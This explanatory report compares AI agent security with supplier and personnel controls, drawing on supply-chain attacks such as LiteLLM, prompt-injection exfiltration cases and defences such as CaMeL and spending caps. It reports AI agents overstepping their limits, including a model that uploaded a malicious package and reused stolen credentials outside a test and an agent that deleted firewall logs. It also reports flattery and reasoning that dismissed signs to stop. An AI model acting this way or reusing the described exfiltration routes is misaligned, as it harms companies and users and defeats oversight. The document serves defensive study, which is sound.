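Help Net Security also reports that the package installed the hackerbot-claw bot on users' machines. LiteLLM and PyPI, however, describe a program that stole credentials, and the bot's documented role was in the February break-in at Trivy.

Even the figure of 119,000 downloads does not show how many victims there were, because automated systems may download the same package many times a day for one company, and some copies of 1.82.7 never ran the malicious code. But one infected build machine can hold credentials for a whole company. No source gives the number of credentials stolen through LiteLLM alone.

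Many of those affected may not have known that they used LiteLLM, because it could have been installed automatically with another package. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on LiteLLM directly, and 2,054 of them (88%) would have accepted the malicious versions. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official ready-made image were not affected, because it installs preset versions of its components.

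Three days later the same campaign compromised telnyx, a package for telephone services. Datadog Security Labs traced the campaign through Trivy, npm (another package library) and the security company Checkmarx. It says the attackers took over genuine projects rather than relying on imitations with similar names. Each theft gave them credentials they could use to get into the next project.

Investigators blame an extortion group called TeamPCP. In August 2026 Australian police charged two men, aged 21 and 23, who they allege were leading members. *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026) reports that the whole campaign compromised more than 1,000 organisations, and *Two Arrested in Australia Over TeamPCP Supply Chain Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that more than 500,000 credentials were stolen.

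*LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM again in October, after the arrests. This time they used stolen tokens for GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code, to both submit and approve the packages.

### OWASP's wider record

The LiteLLM attack is among the incidents in OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*. The 2025 edition mostly described threats that seemed plausible, but the 2026 edition cites vendor advisories, breach reports or catalogued software flaws for nearly every category of risk to agents.

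The publisher of an email tool called postmark-mcp released 15 clean versions before adding one line of code that sent data out. OWASP describes it as the first malicious MCP server found in the wild. Another entry concerns Cursor, which lets users approve certain harmless commands in advance. An attacker who could alter the surrounding settings could make an approved command run something else, and Cursor would not ask the user again. In both cases, as in the Invariant Labs demonstration, the attacker changed what a tool or command did after someone had approved it by name.

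OWASP also tracked 53 open agent projects and counted their security advisories, which are public notices of flaws. The workflow platform n8n had the most, with 57, followed by Claude Code with 22 and AutoGPT with 15. A higher count doesn't mean a product is more dangerous. People will find and publish more flaws in a project with many users and a diligent security team than in one that nobody examines, and a flaw in an advisory may never have harmed anyone. Because 28 of the 53 projects are coding agents, the sample is also of little use for judging agents that answer customers or handle invoices.

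The incident record has similar limits. OWASP says its quarterly list of incidents is not meant to be exhaustive, and companies have reasons to keep quiet about attacks on systems the public can't inspect. The record also includes failures without an attacker, such as Replit's coding assistant deleting a production database in 2025. The list can show that a kind of attack happens, but not how likely a given company is to suffer one.

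OWASP's ranking of prompt injection as the top risk rests partly on professional judgment. In August 2026 practitioners put it first for the third year running, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports relatively few recorded incidents. Supply-chain compromises may be easier to document, since investigators can study the malicious package and the log of who downloaded it.

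### The contractor who worked for years

The most similar human threat is a contractor who has a key to the building. Someone may bribe the contractor, or a criminal may take the job to get the key.

XZ Utils is a case of the second kind. Most Linux systems include this free file-compression program, which one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained for years. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending in useful improvements. The following year, several accounts that nobody has linked to real people complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share the work. Jia Tan gradually became a trusted co-maintainer and began publishing releases.

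In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version of XZ Utils with a backdoor hidden in what looked like test files. On some systems the backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on a server through its remote-login program. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual, traced the delay to XZ Utils and published a warning on 29 March. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but few machines in ordinary use. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

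Jia Tan had earned the access through two years of good work, much as the North Korean IT workers kept their jobs by doing them well. The publisher of postmark-mcp built a similar record with 15 clean versions, though it is unclear whether the publisher intended to deceive users from the start.

In LiteLLM's case, by contrast, nobody at Trivy or LiteLLM seems to have betrayed anyone. The attackers stole Trivy's credentials, and Aqua left them a way in when it replaced those credentials. An employer whose honest contractor had their passes stolen would cancel the passes and check every room they opened.

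Compromised software can reach far more places than a dishonest contractor, who can work in only a few buildings. LiteLLM's malicious versions were distributed more than 119,000 times in two and a half hours. A software replacement can also be harder to notice. Someone may spot a stranger in the usual electrician's overalls, but an automatic update can replace a program overnight under the same name.

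A contractor also has no authority over the clerk's other work. If the firm that services the franking machine stuck a label on it asking staff to forward all customer letters to the firm, most clerks would ask a manager. A tool description is like that label, and the agent in Invariant Labs' second experiment followed the instructions in one. But employees trust suppliers on matters that seem to be the supplier's business. Fraudsters exploit this by taking over a supplier's email account and sending new bank details, which a clerk may well accept.

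### Which supplier controls carry over

Companies already have ways to manage risky suppliers. Most of these apply to an agent's code with little change, but they work less well for text.

**Version pinning** means accepting only one known version of a component. It protected users of LiteLLM's official image. The version has to be identified by its contents, though, because a label can move, as those on Trivy did. Programmers use a hash for this, a short value H(d) calculated from a file or text d. Changing a single word almost certainly produces a different value. Invariant Labs suggests doing the same for tool descriptions. The harness would store H(d) when the user approves a tool and refuse to load any later description d′ unless

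H(d′) = H(d).

This would stop the rug pull, but not a description that was hostile from the start. The operator of a remote server could also leave the description unchanged but change what the server does with its inputs or what text it returns. A company that rents its model has even less control, because it may be able to request a dated version but can't check that the weights are the same.

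**Quarantining updates** means waiting before installing them. PyPI recommends this and gives three days as an example. That would have been more than long enough to avoid the compromised releases of LiteLLM and telnyx, the second of which was available for 3 hours 42 minutes. It would not have helped with XZ Utils, whose backdoor went unnoticed for 34 days. Waiting also delays genuine security fixes, so PyPI advises companies to install those sooner. A delay works only if someone examines the new version in the meantime, as McMahon did when he found the LiteLLM malware because he had installed it.

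An **inventory** lists every component, including those that arrive inside other components. It doesn't prevent a compromise, but a company that had one on 24 March would have known within minutes whether it used LiteLLM and which credentials to replace. Inventories for ordinary software list packages and versions. An agent's inventory would also need the model version, the skills, the hooks and the full text of each tool description, since a change in any of them can change what the agent does.

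**Review** is harder to carry over. One of OWASP's projects released about 21 new versions a week on average, and few customers could read them all. Automated scanners help with familiar code, but they missed nearly half the malicious hooks and all of Liu and colleagues' first prose skills. A person reading one of those skills would have a better chance of catching it, at least if the harness displayed the text and the reader asked why a tool for tidying code needed to report passwords. Hooks would be easier to control, because a harness can detect any new command and require fresh approval for it without judging what the command is for.

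**Signing** confirms where a component came from. The publisher's software hashes the file and signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the file hasn't changed and that the signer had the private key. LiteLLM has signed its ready-made images since the March attack. PyPI offers Trusted Publishers, which replaces long-lasting upload passwords with short-lived ones tied to a project's official release process.

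FutureSearch argues that Trusted Publishers would have prevented the March attack. It would have made a stolen password much less useful. But the service did not support CircleCI, which LiteLLM used to build its releases, so LiteLLM would first have had to move its publishing elsewhere. The malicious scanner was also running inside the release process, and might have been able to misuse a short-lived password too. In October the attackers used stolen tokens to approve the release themselves, so a customer who checked only that someone had approved it would have accepted it.

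A signature is only as trustworthy as the person who holds the key. Collin later confirmed that Jia Tan had created and signed the backdoored releases of XZ Utils, so anyone who checked the signature would have found it valid. Similarly, checking the connection's certificate would not have warned the agent that received Alibaba Cloud's request for a user's login details, because the certificate was genuine.

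Even an honest signer can't guarantee that a tool description is safe to obey. Suppose the courier company signs a description that tells agents to include the customer's full record with every tracking request, because its support staff find that useful. This is harmless for an agent that holds only names and parcel numbers, but the refund agent would also send purchase histories and notes about complaints. The signature would correctly show that the courier wrote the description and that nobody had altered it, but whether an agent should comply depends on what else it can reach, which the courier may not know.

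## Limiting what a deceived agent can do

The courier's request for full customer records can do harm only if the refund agent can both read those records and send them out. A company can remove either ability without working out whether the request is honest.

Firms cap what a clerk can pay out without a manager's approval, and the cap still holds when a customer fools the clerk. OpenAI advises designers to ask which controls would apply to a person in the same job, and to build those for the agent.

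### Sources, sinks and the largest possible loss

OpenAI uses source-sink analysis to decide where limits are needed. An attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The refund agent's sources are everything it reads that outsiders can write, such as customers' emails and the courier's web page. The company running the agent can't block most of these sources, because the agent has to read them to do its job, but it can limit each sink.

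| Sink | What an attacker could gain | A limit outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Refund tool | Money | The payment system pays only the card used for the order, and never more than the price |
| Email tool | Other customers' details | The mail system sends only to the address on the order |
| Courier lookup | Details hidden in the web address that the agent requests | The harness builds the web address itself from the parcel number |
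| Saved notes | Influence over later refunds | The harness saves only set fields, such as a preference for replacements |

Money is the easiest sink to put a number on. Suppose the agent handles 200 refund requests a day and the payment system refuses any refund above £50. An attacker who controlled every decision could take 200 × £50 = £10,000 a day, and more by sending more emails, so a cap on each refund does not limit the total. A daily cap does. If c is the cap per refund, n the number of refunds requested in a day, D the daily cap and T the number of days before someone notices, the maximum loss is

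T × min(n × c, D).

A daily cap of £1,000 and a weekly check of the accounts limit the company's loss to £7,000, even if every decision is hostile. Without the cap, the same 200 emails a day could cost it £70,000 before the check.

A daily cap of £1,000 on an agent's payments limits losses only if the payment system tracks and enforces it, since an attacker may talk a model out of a limit that exists only in its instructions. The cap also has to cover all copies of the agent together, or ten copies could lose £10,000 a day. It should apply to any 24-hour period, because if it resets at midnight, an attacker can take £1,000 at 11.55 p.m. and another £1,000 ten minutes later.

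The cap can delay honest customers' claims. If a bad batch of lamps leads customers to claim £1,500 in one day, some of them will have to wait for a supervisor. An attacker could also use up the allowance to cause such delays.

An agent's access to data is harder to cap than its spending. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an agent that reads customers' cases and drafts replies. A person who reviews each reply can stop a bad email, but the agent has already read the sensitive records, which might leak through another route the company permits. The guide therefore tells companies to limit what the agent can read as well as what it can send.

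### Permissions that fall as the agent reads

David C passes on a simple rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. If A is the set of people whose text is in the context window, and P(a) is what the company would let person a do directly, the agent may do only what is in

the intersection of P(a) over all a in A.

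The refund agent can use every tool while its context window holds only the company's instructions. Once the harness adds a customer's email, the agent can do only what that customer could do by logging in to the company's website, such as viewing her own orders or filing a claim. It can't open anyone else's order, however persuasive her email is.

The company ought to decide anyway whether a customer who reports damage is entitled to a refund on her word alone. If she is entitled to one of up to £50, the agent can still pay her. If not, a person or program that has not read her email has to decide whether to pay.

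The rule causes a problem when the agent reads text from several people. The courier has no right to issue refunds, so the agent would lose the refund tool as soon as it loaded the courier's page to check the claim. A designer can avoid this by keeping text from different authors in separate context windows.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) offers a quicker test for the risk of data theft. An attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. The agent in the restructuring email attack met all three conditions. Willison advises users to avoid the combination. He distrusts filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

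Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the test to other kinds of harm. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change something or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should not work unsupervised. It needs a person's approval or some other reliable check.

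The refund agent has all three. Without A, it could handle only forms filled in by staff, which defeats the purpose. Without B, it could explain the returns policy but not look up an order. Giving up C is the most practical choice. The agent would read the email and the order, then draft a refund for a supervisor or a fixed program to approve.

Meta's test is crude because it treats a £5 refund and a £5 million transfer the same way. Meta presents it as a supplement to least privilege, which means giving a worker or program only the access its current task needs. But a designer can apply the test in a minute, and it catches dangerous combinations that reviewing one tool at a time would miss.

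Cutting off an agent's communication is often the least disruptive option, but it is hard to do completely because data can escape through destinations the designers allowed. Willison has collected several such cases. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only a short list of websites, but the list included Anthropic's own service for developers. Researchers supplied a key to their own account on that service and had the agent upload the user's files there. Salesforce's agent could load images from an approved domain whose registration had expired, so researchers registered the domain and received the data.

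In a third case, Claude's web tool could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. Anthropic fixed this by stopping the tool from following links on pages it had fetched.

OpenAI's defence, Safe Url, looks for requests that would send a third party something the assistant learned in the conversation. When it finds one, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and has the agent try another way. In June 2026 OpenAI also released Lockdown Mode, which limits outgoing requests in general. Willison likes this mode because its limits don't depend on the decision of an AI model, which an attacker could manipulate. But a prompt injection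 can still distort ChatGPT's answers, and the mode removes some functionality. OpenAI's security chief says it is not meant for everyone, but considers the added protection worth the lost functionality for people at higher risk.

### Six designs that keep hostile text away from decisions

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build an agent so that untrusted text it has taken in cannot trigger any consequential action.

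| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results | Lead it to pick the wrong action on the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its sequence of tool calls before it reads outside material | Change what goes into those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Spoil the answer about that document |
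| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another, with no tools, reads the untrusted text | Corrupt the text that the second model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and tool-less models | Corrupt the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system turns the user's message into a request, then deletes the message | Shape the request, but not the reply written afterwards |

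Each pattern makes the agent less flexible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a furniture shop's chatbot that matches each message to a list of approved requests. At worst, an attacker can trigger an approved request, but the chatbot will turn away an honest customer whose problem the developers did not foresee.

In the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, a second model reads untrusted text so that the planning model doesn't have to. The planning model might have the second model extract an address from an email and store it under a label such as VAR. It can then issue an instruction to email VAR, and an ordinary program substitutes the real address when it sends the message. This works much like a parameterised query, but the attacker may still control the stored value.

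### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, deals with that weakness by recording where every value came from. It would work on the refund agent as follows.

1. **Trusted plan.** A privileged model receives the company's task and the list of tools, but not the customer's email. It writes a short program: get the order number and the reason from the email, look up the order, check the courier's record, and refund the price if the reason is damage.
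2. **Quarantined reading.** The program passes the email to a second model that has no tools. This model can only fill in set fields, here an order number and a reason from a fixed list. The privileged model does not see what it writes.
3. **Tracked data.** A special interpreter runs the program line by line and labels each value with its sources and with who may receive it. A value calculated from two others inherits the sources of both, so sources(f(x, y)) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y).
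4. **Policy check.** Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with rules the company has written. If a call breaks a rule, the interpreter stops it or asks a person.

Suppose the email contains an order to send £50 to a bank account. The quarantined model may follow the order and write the account number in a field, but no step in the plan uses that number. If a badly written plan did use it, the policy would reject a payee that came from an email.

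A rule against using anything influenced by an email would block every refund, because even the order record depends on the order number the customer supplied. The company must therefore specify when it will accept such a value, for instance when the customer's verified address matches the one on the order.

CaMeL prevents text from triggering actions that its author has no authority to request, but it does not detect lies. If a customer falsely reports a cracked lamp, the reason field will contain "damage", as the company intended, and the refund will go through. The company still has to decide how much to trust customers' claims.

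Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the mock tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. *SecureClaw* (2026) reported a much lower completion rate for an adapted version of CaMeL's published code, tested on all 97 tasks and 629 attacks. No attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks (30%) when there was no attack, and completed its task in only 195 of the 629 attack tests. The researchers' own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59 tasks without an attack and 356 under attack. Differences in the models and in the adaptation may explain much of the gap between 77% and 30%, and the researchers had a rival system to promote.

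An agent that must plan before it reads can't easily carry out a request such as "do whatever my manager asks in this email", and it struggles when each step depends on the result of the last. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the planner has to prepare for whatever might appear. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo.

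### What the newer designs cost

Several teams tried in 2026 to keep most of CaMeL's protection while losing fewer tasks.

| Test and measure | CaMeL | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| SecureClaw: tasks completed without an attack | 29 of 97 | 59 of 97 |
| Agent-Sentry: attacks blocked | 99.3% | 94.3% |
| Agent-Sentry: tasks completed | 31.0% | 95.1% |
| Agent-Sentry: time per run | 26.6 seconds | 4.3 seconds |
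| AgentSys: tokens used on AgentDojo | 6.09 million | 3.25 million |

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) saves time by using a quick classifier for most tool calls and sending only about 3% of them to a language model, which checks whether the user's request justifies the action. If the user never asked the agent to email anyone, the system blocks the email, even if the address is on an approved list. *AgentSys* (2026) used about half as many tokens as CaMeL, though two other recent defences, Progent and DRIFT, used even fewer.

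The newer system's designers ran the comparison in each case, and the rows come from different experiments. Agent-Sentry's result also involves a trade-off, because it let through 5.7% of attacks, about eight times CaMeL's 0.7%. An attacker can also search for a classifier's mistakes, as Nasr and colleagues did with earlier defences. CaMeL's policy check doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so clever wording helps the attacker less.

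*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a system that keeps firm rules but drops the separate planner. One model works in an ordinary loop and writes code. Before the code runs, a type checker rejects it if it would send information where the policy forbids. The system completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL and blocked all but one injection. The exception was a hotel review containing a recommendation for hotel B. The agent correctly booked hotel A but quoted the review to the user, and AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted the mention of hotel B as a successful attack.

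Isolating an agent does little to prevent attacks if it keeps all its tools. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) ran an agent under seL4, an operating-system kernel that lets each program use only the functions it has explicit permission for. When the agent had permission for every function, attacks on the banking and Slack tasks succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 52% without seL4.

### Separate accounts and short-lived credentials

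An agent that logs in as an employee can do everything the employee can do. This is convenient to set up, but an assistant that needs to read one calendar may also be able to delete files and approve invoices. The company's records will list the agent's actions under the employee's name.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends giving each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys and listing it in a register. Systems should refuse any agent that is not listed. In the guidance's example, an attacker compromises a minor tool used by a procurement agent that has broad access to finance, email and contracts. The attacker then uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted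 agent took every action.

OpenAI's guide for enterprises describes how narrower access could work. When someone gives an agent a task, the system creates a token that records who asked, which agent is working and what the task allows. The agent's harness exchanges the token for a credential that works briefly, on one system, for one purpose. The refund agent might receive permission to refund up to £38 on a single order within the next five minutes. A thief would gain very little from that credential, whereas the passwords stolen in the LiteLLM attack kept working.

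This is close to Hardy's remedy for the confused compiler. The credential both identifies the order and authorises the refund, so the agent can't use the company's general authority to refund an order that a stranger has named. For the same reason, the order database should check permission on every request. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a support agent whose system checks permissions only at start-up. When an attacker compromises its scheduling component, the agent keeps using the old approvals, and the attacker reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

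If something goes wrong, the company has to both stop the agent and cancel its credentials. OpenAI points out that ending a task may leave a valid token in another system, and that cancelling a credential does not halt work already under way.

The six agencies tell organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The UK's NCSC published interim advice in August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC called for sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access, and that formal guidance would follow.

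### Human approval and its limits

Asking a person before each risky action, which seems the most obvious safeguard, works badly when the requests are frequent, because people stop reading them. This is known as approval fatigue.

The largest measurement comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. During each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more permission requests. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

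The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real developer would. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product. But its usage data is consistent with the result, since users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are presumably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

Using both checks would have helped surprisingly little. People refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so the two checks together would have caught 943, or just under 90%. The numbers are small, but this suggests that the commands auto mode missed were also hard for people to spot.

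Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant clicking, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also doubts that it could stop a malicious package whose instructions present a harmful download as a normal step in running tests.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, often because of fatigue from hundreds of requests per session. In 31 of the 105, the request did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but does not show the code in the script.

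A company can make its reviewers more effective by sending them fewer requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited supply, which harmless requests use up. It compares a system that asks a person to review five actions a day with one that asks for 500. In the second system, the reviewer may be approving everything by the three-hundredth request, even though that system looks more careful. The study used modelling and did not test human reviewers, though Anthropic's figures for long sessions support the idea.

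A reviewer's decision also depends on what they are shown. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may simply disagree with more of the plans, but a plan also gives them more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most products instead show the raw command on a single line.

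The supervisor might review only the refund agent's claims above £50, and see the order, the payee and the courier's record for each, taken directly from the source systems. The agent's own summary would be a poor basis for the decision, because an agent that believes a false story will repeat it. The company should also set the £50 threshold itself, as the Australian Signals Directorate says that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

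### Separation of duties

Companies often split a sensitive job between two employees, so that the person who adds a new supplier can't also pay it. A dishonest employee then needs an accomplice, and a fraudster has to fool two people.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a similar split for agents, with separate roles for coordinating, reading and acting. This can work very well if the acting agent never receives the text the reading agent processes. With that restriction, the design is the same as the dual LLM pattern, and an attacker who hijacks the reading agent gains no access to tools.

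The agencies also suggest that several agents should approve actions of moderate risk, and that a person should also approve high-risk ones. Approval by several agents adds less protection than it seems to if they are copies of one model and read the same email, because they are likely to make the same mistake. In *Could AI Agents Be the Next Insider Threat?* (Alger, 2026), Kevin Surace, chief executive of the security company TokenCore, goes further and says that approval by another agent is not acceptable for important actions. His company has a commercial interest in authentication, and the rule seems too broad. A different model that sees only the order record and the proposed refund would add some protection. A fixed program that compares the refund with the price would add more, because the wording of an email cannot change its result.

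### Limits that are too tight or too loose

The main objection to all these measures is that tight limits prevent the agent from doing the work it was deployed to do, while limits loose enough for useful work still let an attacker do harm without breaking them.

CaMeL's lost tasks support the first half of the objection. Tight limits can also lead people to remove them. Sixty-two percent of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission requests or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

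An agent can stay within its permissions and still do something it shouldn't. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that finds a document-signing subscription about to lapse. Renewing it would help the agent process invoices, and its permissions cover both the supplier and the amount. But renewing means signing a new contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. An employee would probably recognise this and ask first. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate, a malicious employee asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has permission to write to those files, so it deletes the evidence in them.

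Permitted actions can also be harmful in combination. The refund agent may change a customer's email address, and it may send order details to the address on file. An attacker who gets it to replace a customer's address with their own and then send the order details receives that customer's information, even though the mail system sent it only to the address on file. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that links each request to the actions before it, so that a reviewer can see their combined effect. A simpler fix would be to withhold personal details for a few days after any change of email address.

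How much usefulness an agent loses to limits depends on its job. A refund agent repeats a few actions, so the company can permit only those and lose little. A general assistant that might have to do anything on a computer would lose far more, so its owner has a harder choice. Judging by the 2026 systems, some of the loss also comes from early designs, although those systems gave up some security to reduce it.

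A cap is meant to keep the harm an agent can do within its limits bearable. Shops that accept returns already lose some money to dishonest customers and allow for it in their prices. If the refund agent saves the company more than fraud costs, and fraud can cost at most £7,000 a week, the company can reasonably use the agent. This reasoning fails when money can't repair the harm, as with leaked medical records. In such cases, the company has to remove one of Meta's three properties or not use an agent.

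### Moving a clerk's limits to an agent

Caps and payee rules work the same way for agents as for people, because the payment system applies them to whoever makes the request. The company can also test them in the same way, for example by trying to issue a £51 refund when the cap is £50.

Some measures work better on agents than on human workers. A quarantined model can read each email, write down the order number and retain nothing else, whereas a clerk can't forget the rest of a letter on request. Software can also get new credentials for each task with almost no effort, a routine that would frustrate staff. Removing access that is no longer needed is easier with an agent too, because employees may resent the loss as a slight to their pride or seniority.

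Requiring approval is a weaker safeguard when the approver is a copy of the agent, or a person who receives requests faster than anyone could read them. A company that copies a clerk's permissions to an agent may also leave out limits that the clerk's pace and common sense had supplied. A clerk who could answer only 60 emails a day could not have issued 200 refunds in a day, so nobody needed to write a daily cap. Nor did the company need a rule against signing contracts without asking, because a clerk would have asked.

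## Vetting, training, deterring and monitoring an AI worker

A refund cap applies no matter who makes the request, so an employer who relies on caps needs to know very little about the worker. Personnel security instead involves judging whether the worker deserves trust and continues to deserve it. Martin and Mercer divide its measures into three groups. Pre-trust measures, such as vetting, come before an organisation gives someone access. In-trust measures, such as monitoring, continue for as long as the person has access. Foundations, such as governance and workplace culture, support both.

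Nobody knows how well many of these measures work even on people. Martin and Mercer call personnel security an immature discipline whose practices often rest on limited evidence. They also note that technology companies fund much of the research on AI security, and advise caution about claims that no outsider has verified. That caution applies to Anthropic's reports on its own models, which contain some of the most detailed evidence about agents.

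### Background checks and model evaluations

An employer filling a sensitive job may check an applicant's identity documents, criminal record, qualifications and work history, and may look for large debts or links to criminals. Some employers add a psychological assessment. These checks can expose a false CV, but specialists have no reliable way to predict which employees will later do harm. Certain personality traits, such as narcissism, are associated with only a slightly higher risk. Most known insiders turned against their employer after joining, so even a perfect check at hiring would miss many of them.

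None of these checks transfers directly to a model, but Martin and Mercer suggest rough equivalents for most of them.

| Check on a job applicant | Nearest check on a model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| CV | Model card, in which the developer describes the model and its test results | The developer is also the seller |
| Test of skills and honesty | Evaluations, which are sets of test tasks | They cover only situations the testers thought of |
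| Criminal record | Public records of incidents involving the model | Few exist, and a new version starts with none |
| Nationality and education | Where the developer designed and trained the model | A poor guide to what one particular model will do |
| Debts and criminal associates | Training data, and the values the developer instilled afterwards | Outsiders can rarely inspect either |
| Psychological assessment | Tests of the model's "personality" | Results are patchy and depend heavily on the prompt |

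Evaluations are the most useful of these, because a company can run thousands of mock claims through the refund agent overnight. If the model fails on a share p of claims, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. A company that sees no failures in 3,000 tests can be fairly confident that the true failure rate is below 0.1%. At 200 claims a day, a rate just below that could still mean about one failure every five days.

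The calculation also assumes that real claims resemble the test claims. If a backdoor's trigger is a string of ten random letters, one of about 141 trillion possibilities, no ordinary set of test claims will include it. Scanners that search a model's weights for triggers find only some of them. The tests are also out of date once the company gives the agent a new tool.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect. In each, a Claude model got into real companies' systems during a cybersecurity exercise. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's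 database. Anthropic had never tested its models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope.

Anthropic has since added such a test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of trials, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. However, the newer models took such actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the result implies for real systems. Employers have a similar problem with applicants, who know during an interview that someone is judging them.

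Martin and Mercer imagined in 2025 that a body such as the UK AI Security Institute might one day keep records of wrongdoing by AI systems. In August 2026 the institute published something like a first such record. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of a test in nine of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and had run the model without the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's general-release models, so this rate does not predict what an ordinary customer would see. It also applies to only one version of one model. A clerk's record follows the clerk to the next job, but a developer can replace a model within months, and the drop from 80% to 30% suggests that an old record can quickly become misleading.

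Models are easier to vet than job applicants in one important respect, because copies of a model are identical. A company that downloads an open model can compare hashes to confirm that it has the version the testers examined, whereas vetting one clerk doesn't show whether the next can be trusted. But an agent also consists of instructions, tools and memory, and a change to any of these is a reason to test it again.

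### Awareness training and adversarial training

Companies train staff to recognise fraud, though the training lowered the failure rate by only 1.7 percentage points in the California hospital trial. The nearest equivalent for a model is adversarial training.

Retraining a model changes every copy at once, whereas human workers have to be trained individually and can skip the course. When OpenAI retrained its browser agent to resist the resignation email, for example, the change applied to every user's agent. But the copies also share any weakness the training missed. A company that rents its model can't do the training itself. It can add a warning to the agent's instructions, but the warning is text in the same context window as whatever the attacker has written.

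Some training carries over to unfamiliar situations. In the incidents it assessed in September, Anthropic found what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model's written reasoning dismisses evidence that it ought to stop. When Anthropic added more exercises that reward good conduct, biased reasoning became less common on a test kept out of training. Anthropic thinks this may explain why its newer models do better, but it could not find a single cause of the original problem. Training a model to resist a deliberate attacker is harder, because the attacker can search for whatever the training missed, as Nasr and colleagues did with 12 published defences.

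Training can also make a worker easier to deceive. Martin and Mercer cite research showing that models tuned to follow instructions were more vulnerable to manipulation, and other work that found that nearly all mainstream models flattered users. Both findings are from 2024 or earlier. The luxury hotels made a comparable mistake when they penalised staff for hesitating over a guest's request.

### Bribery at Coinbase

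Criminals can bribe some human insiders instead of deceiving them. In May 2025 Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed that criminals had bribed customer-support workers outside the United States to copy customers' records. The workers copied the records of 69,461 people, including names, addresses and images of identity documents. The criminals wanted to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into handing over cryptocurrency. They also demanded $20 million to keep the theft quiet. Coinbase refused, offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction, and estimated that the incident would cost it $180 million to $400 million.

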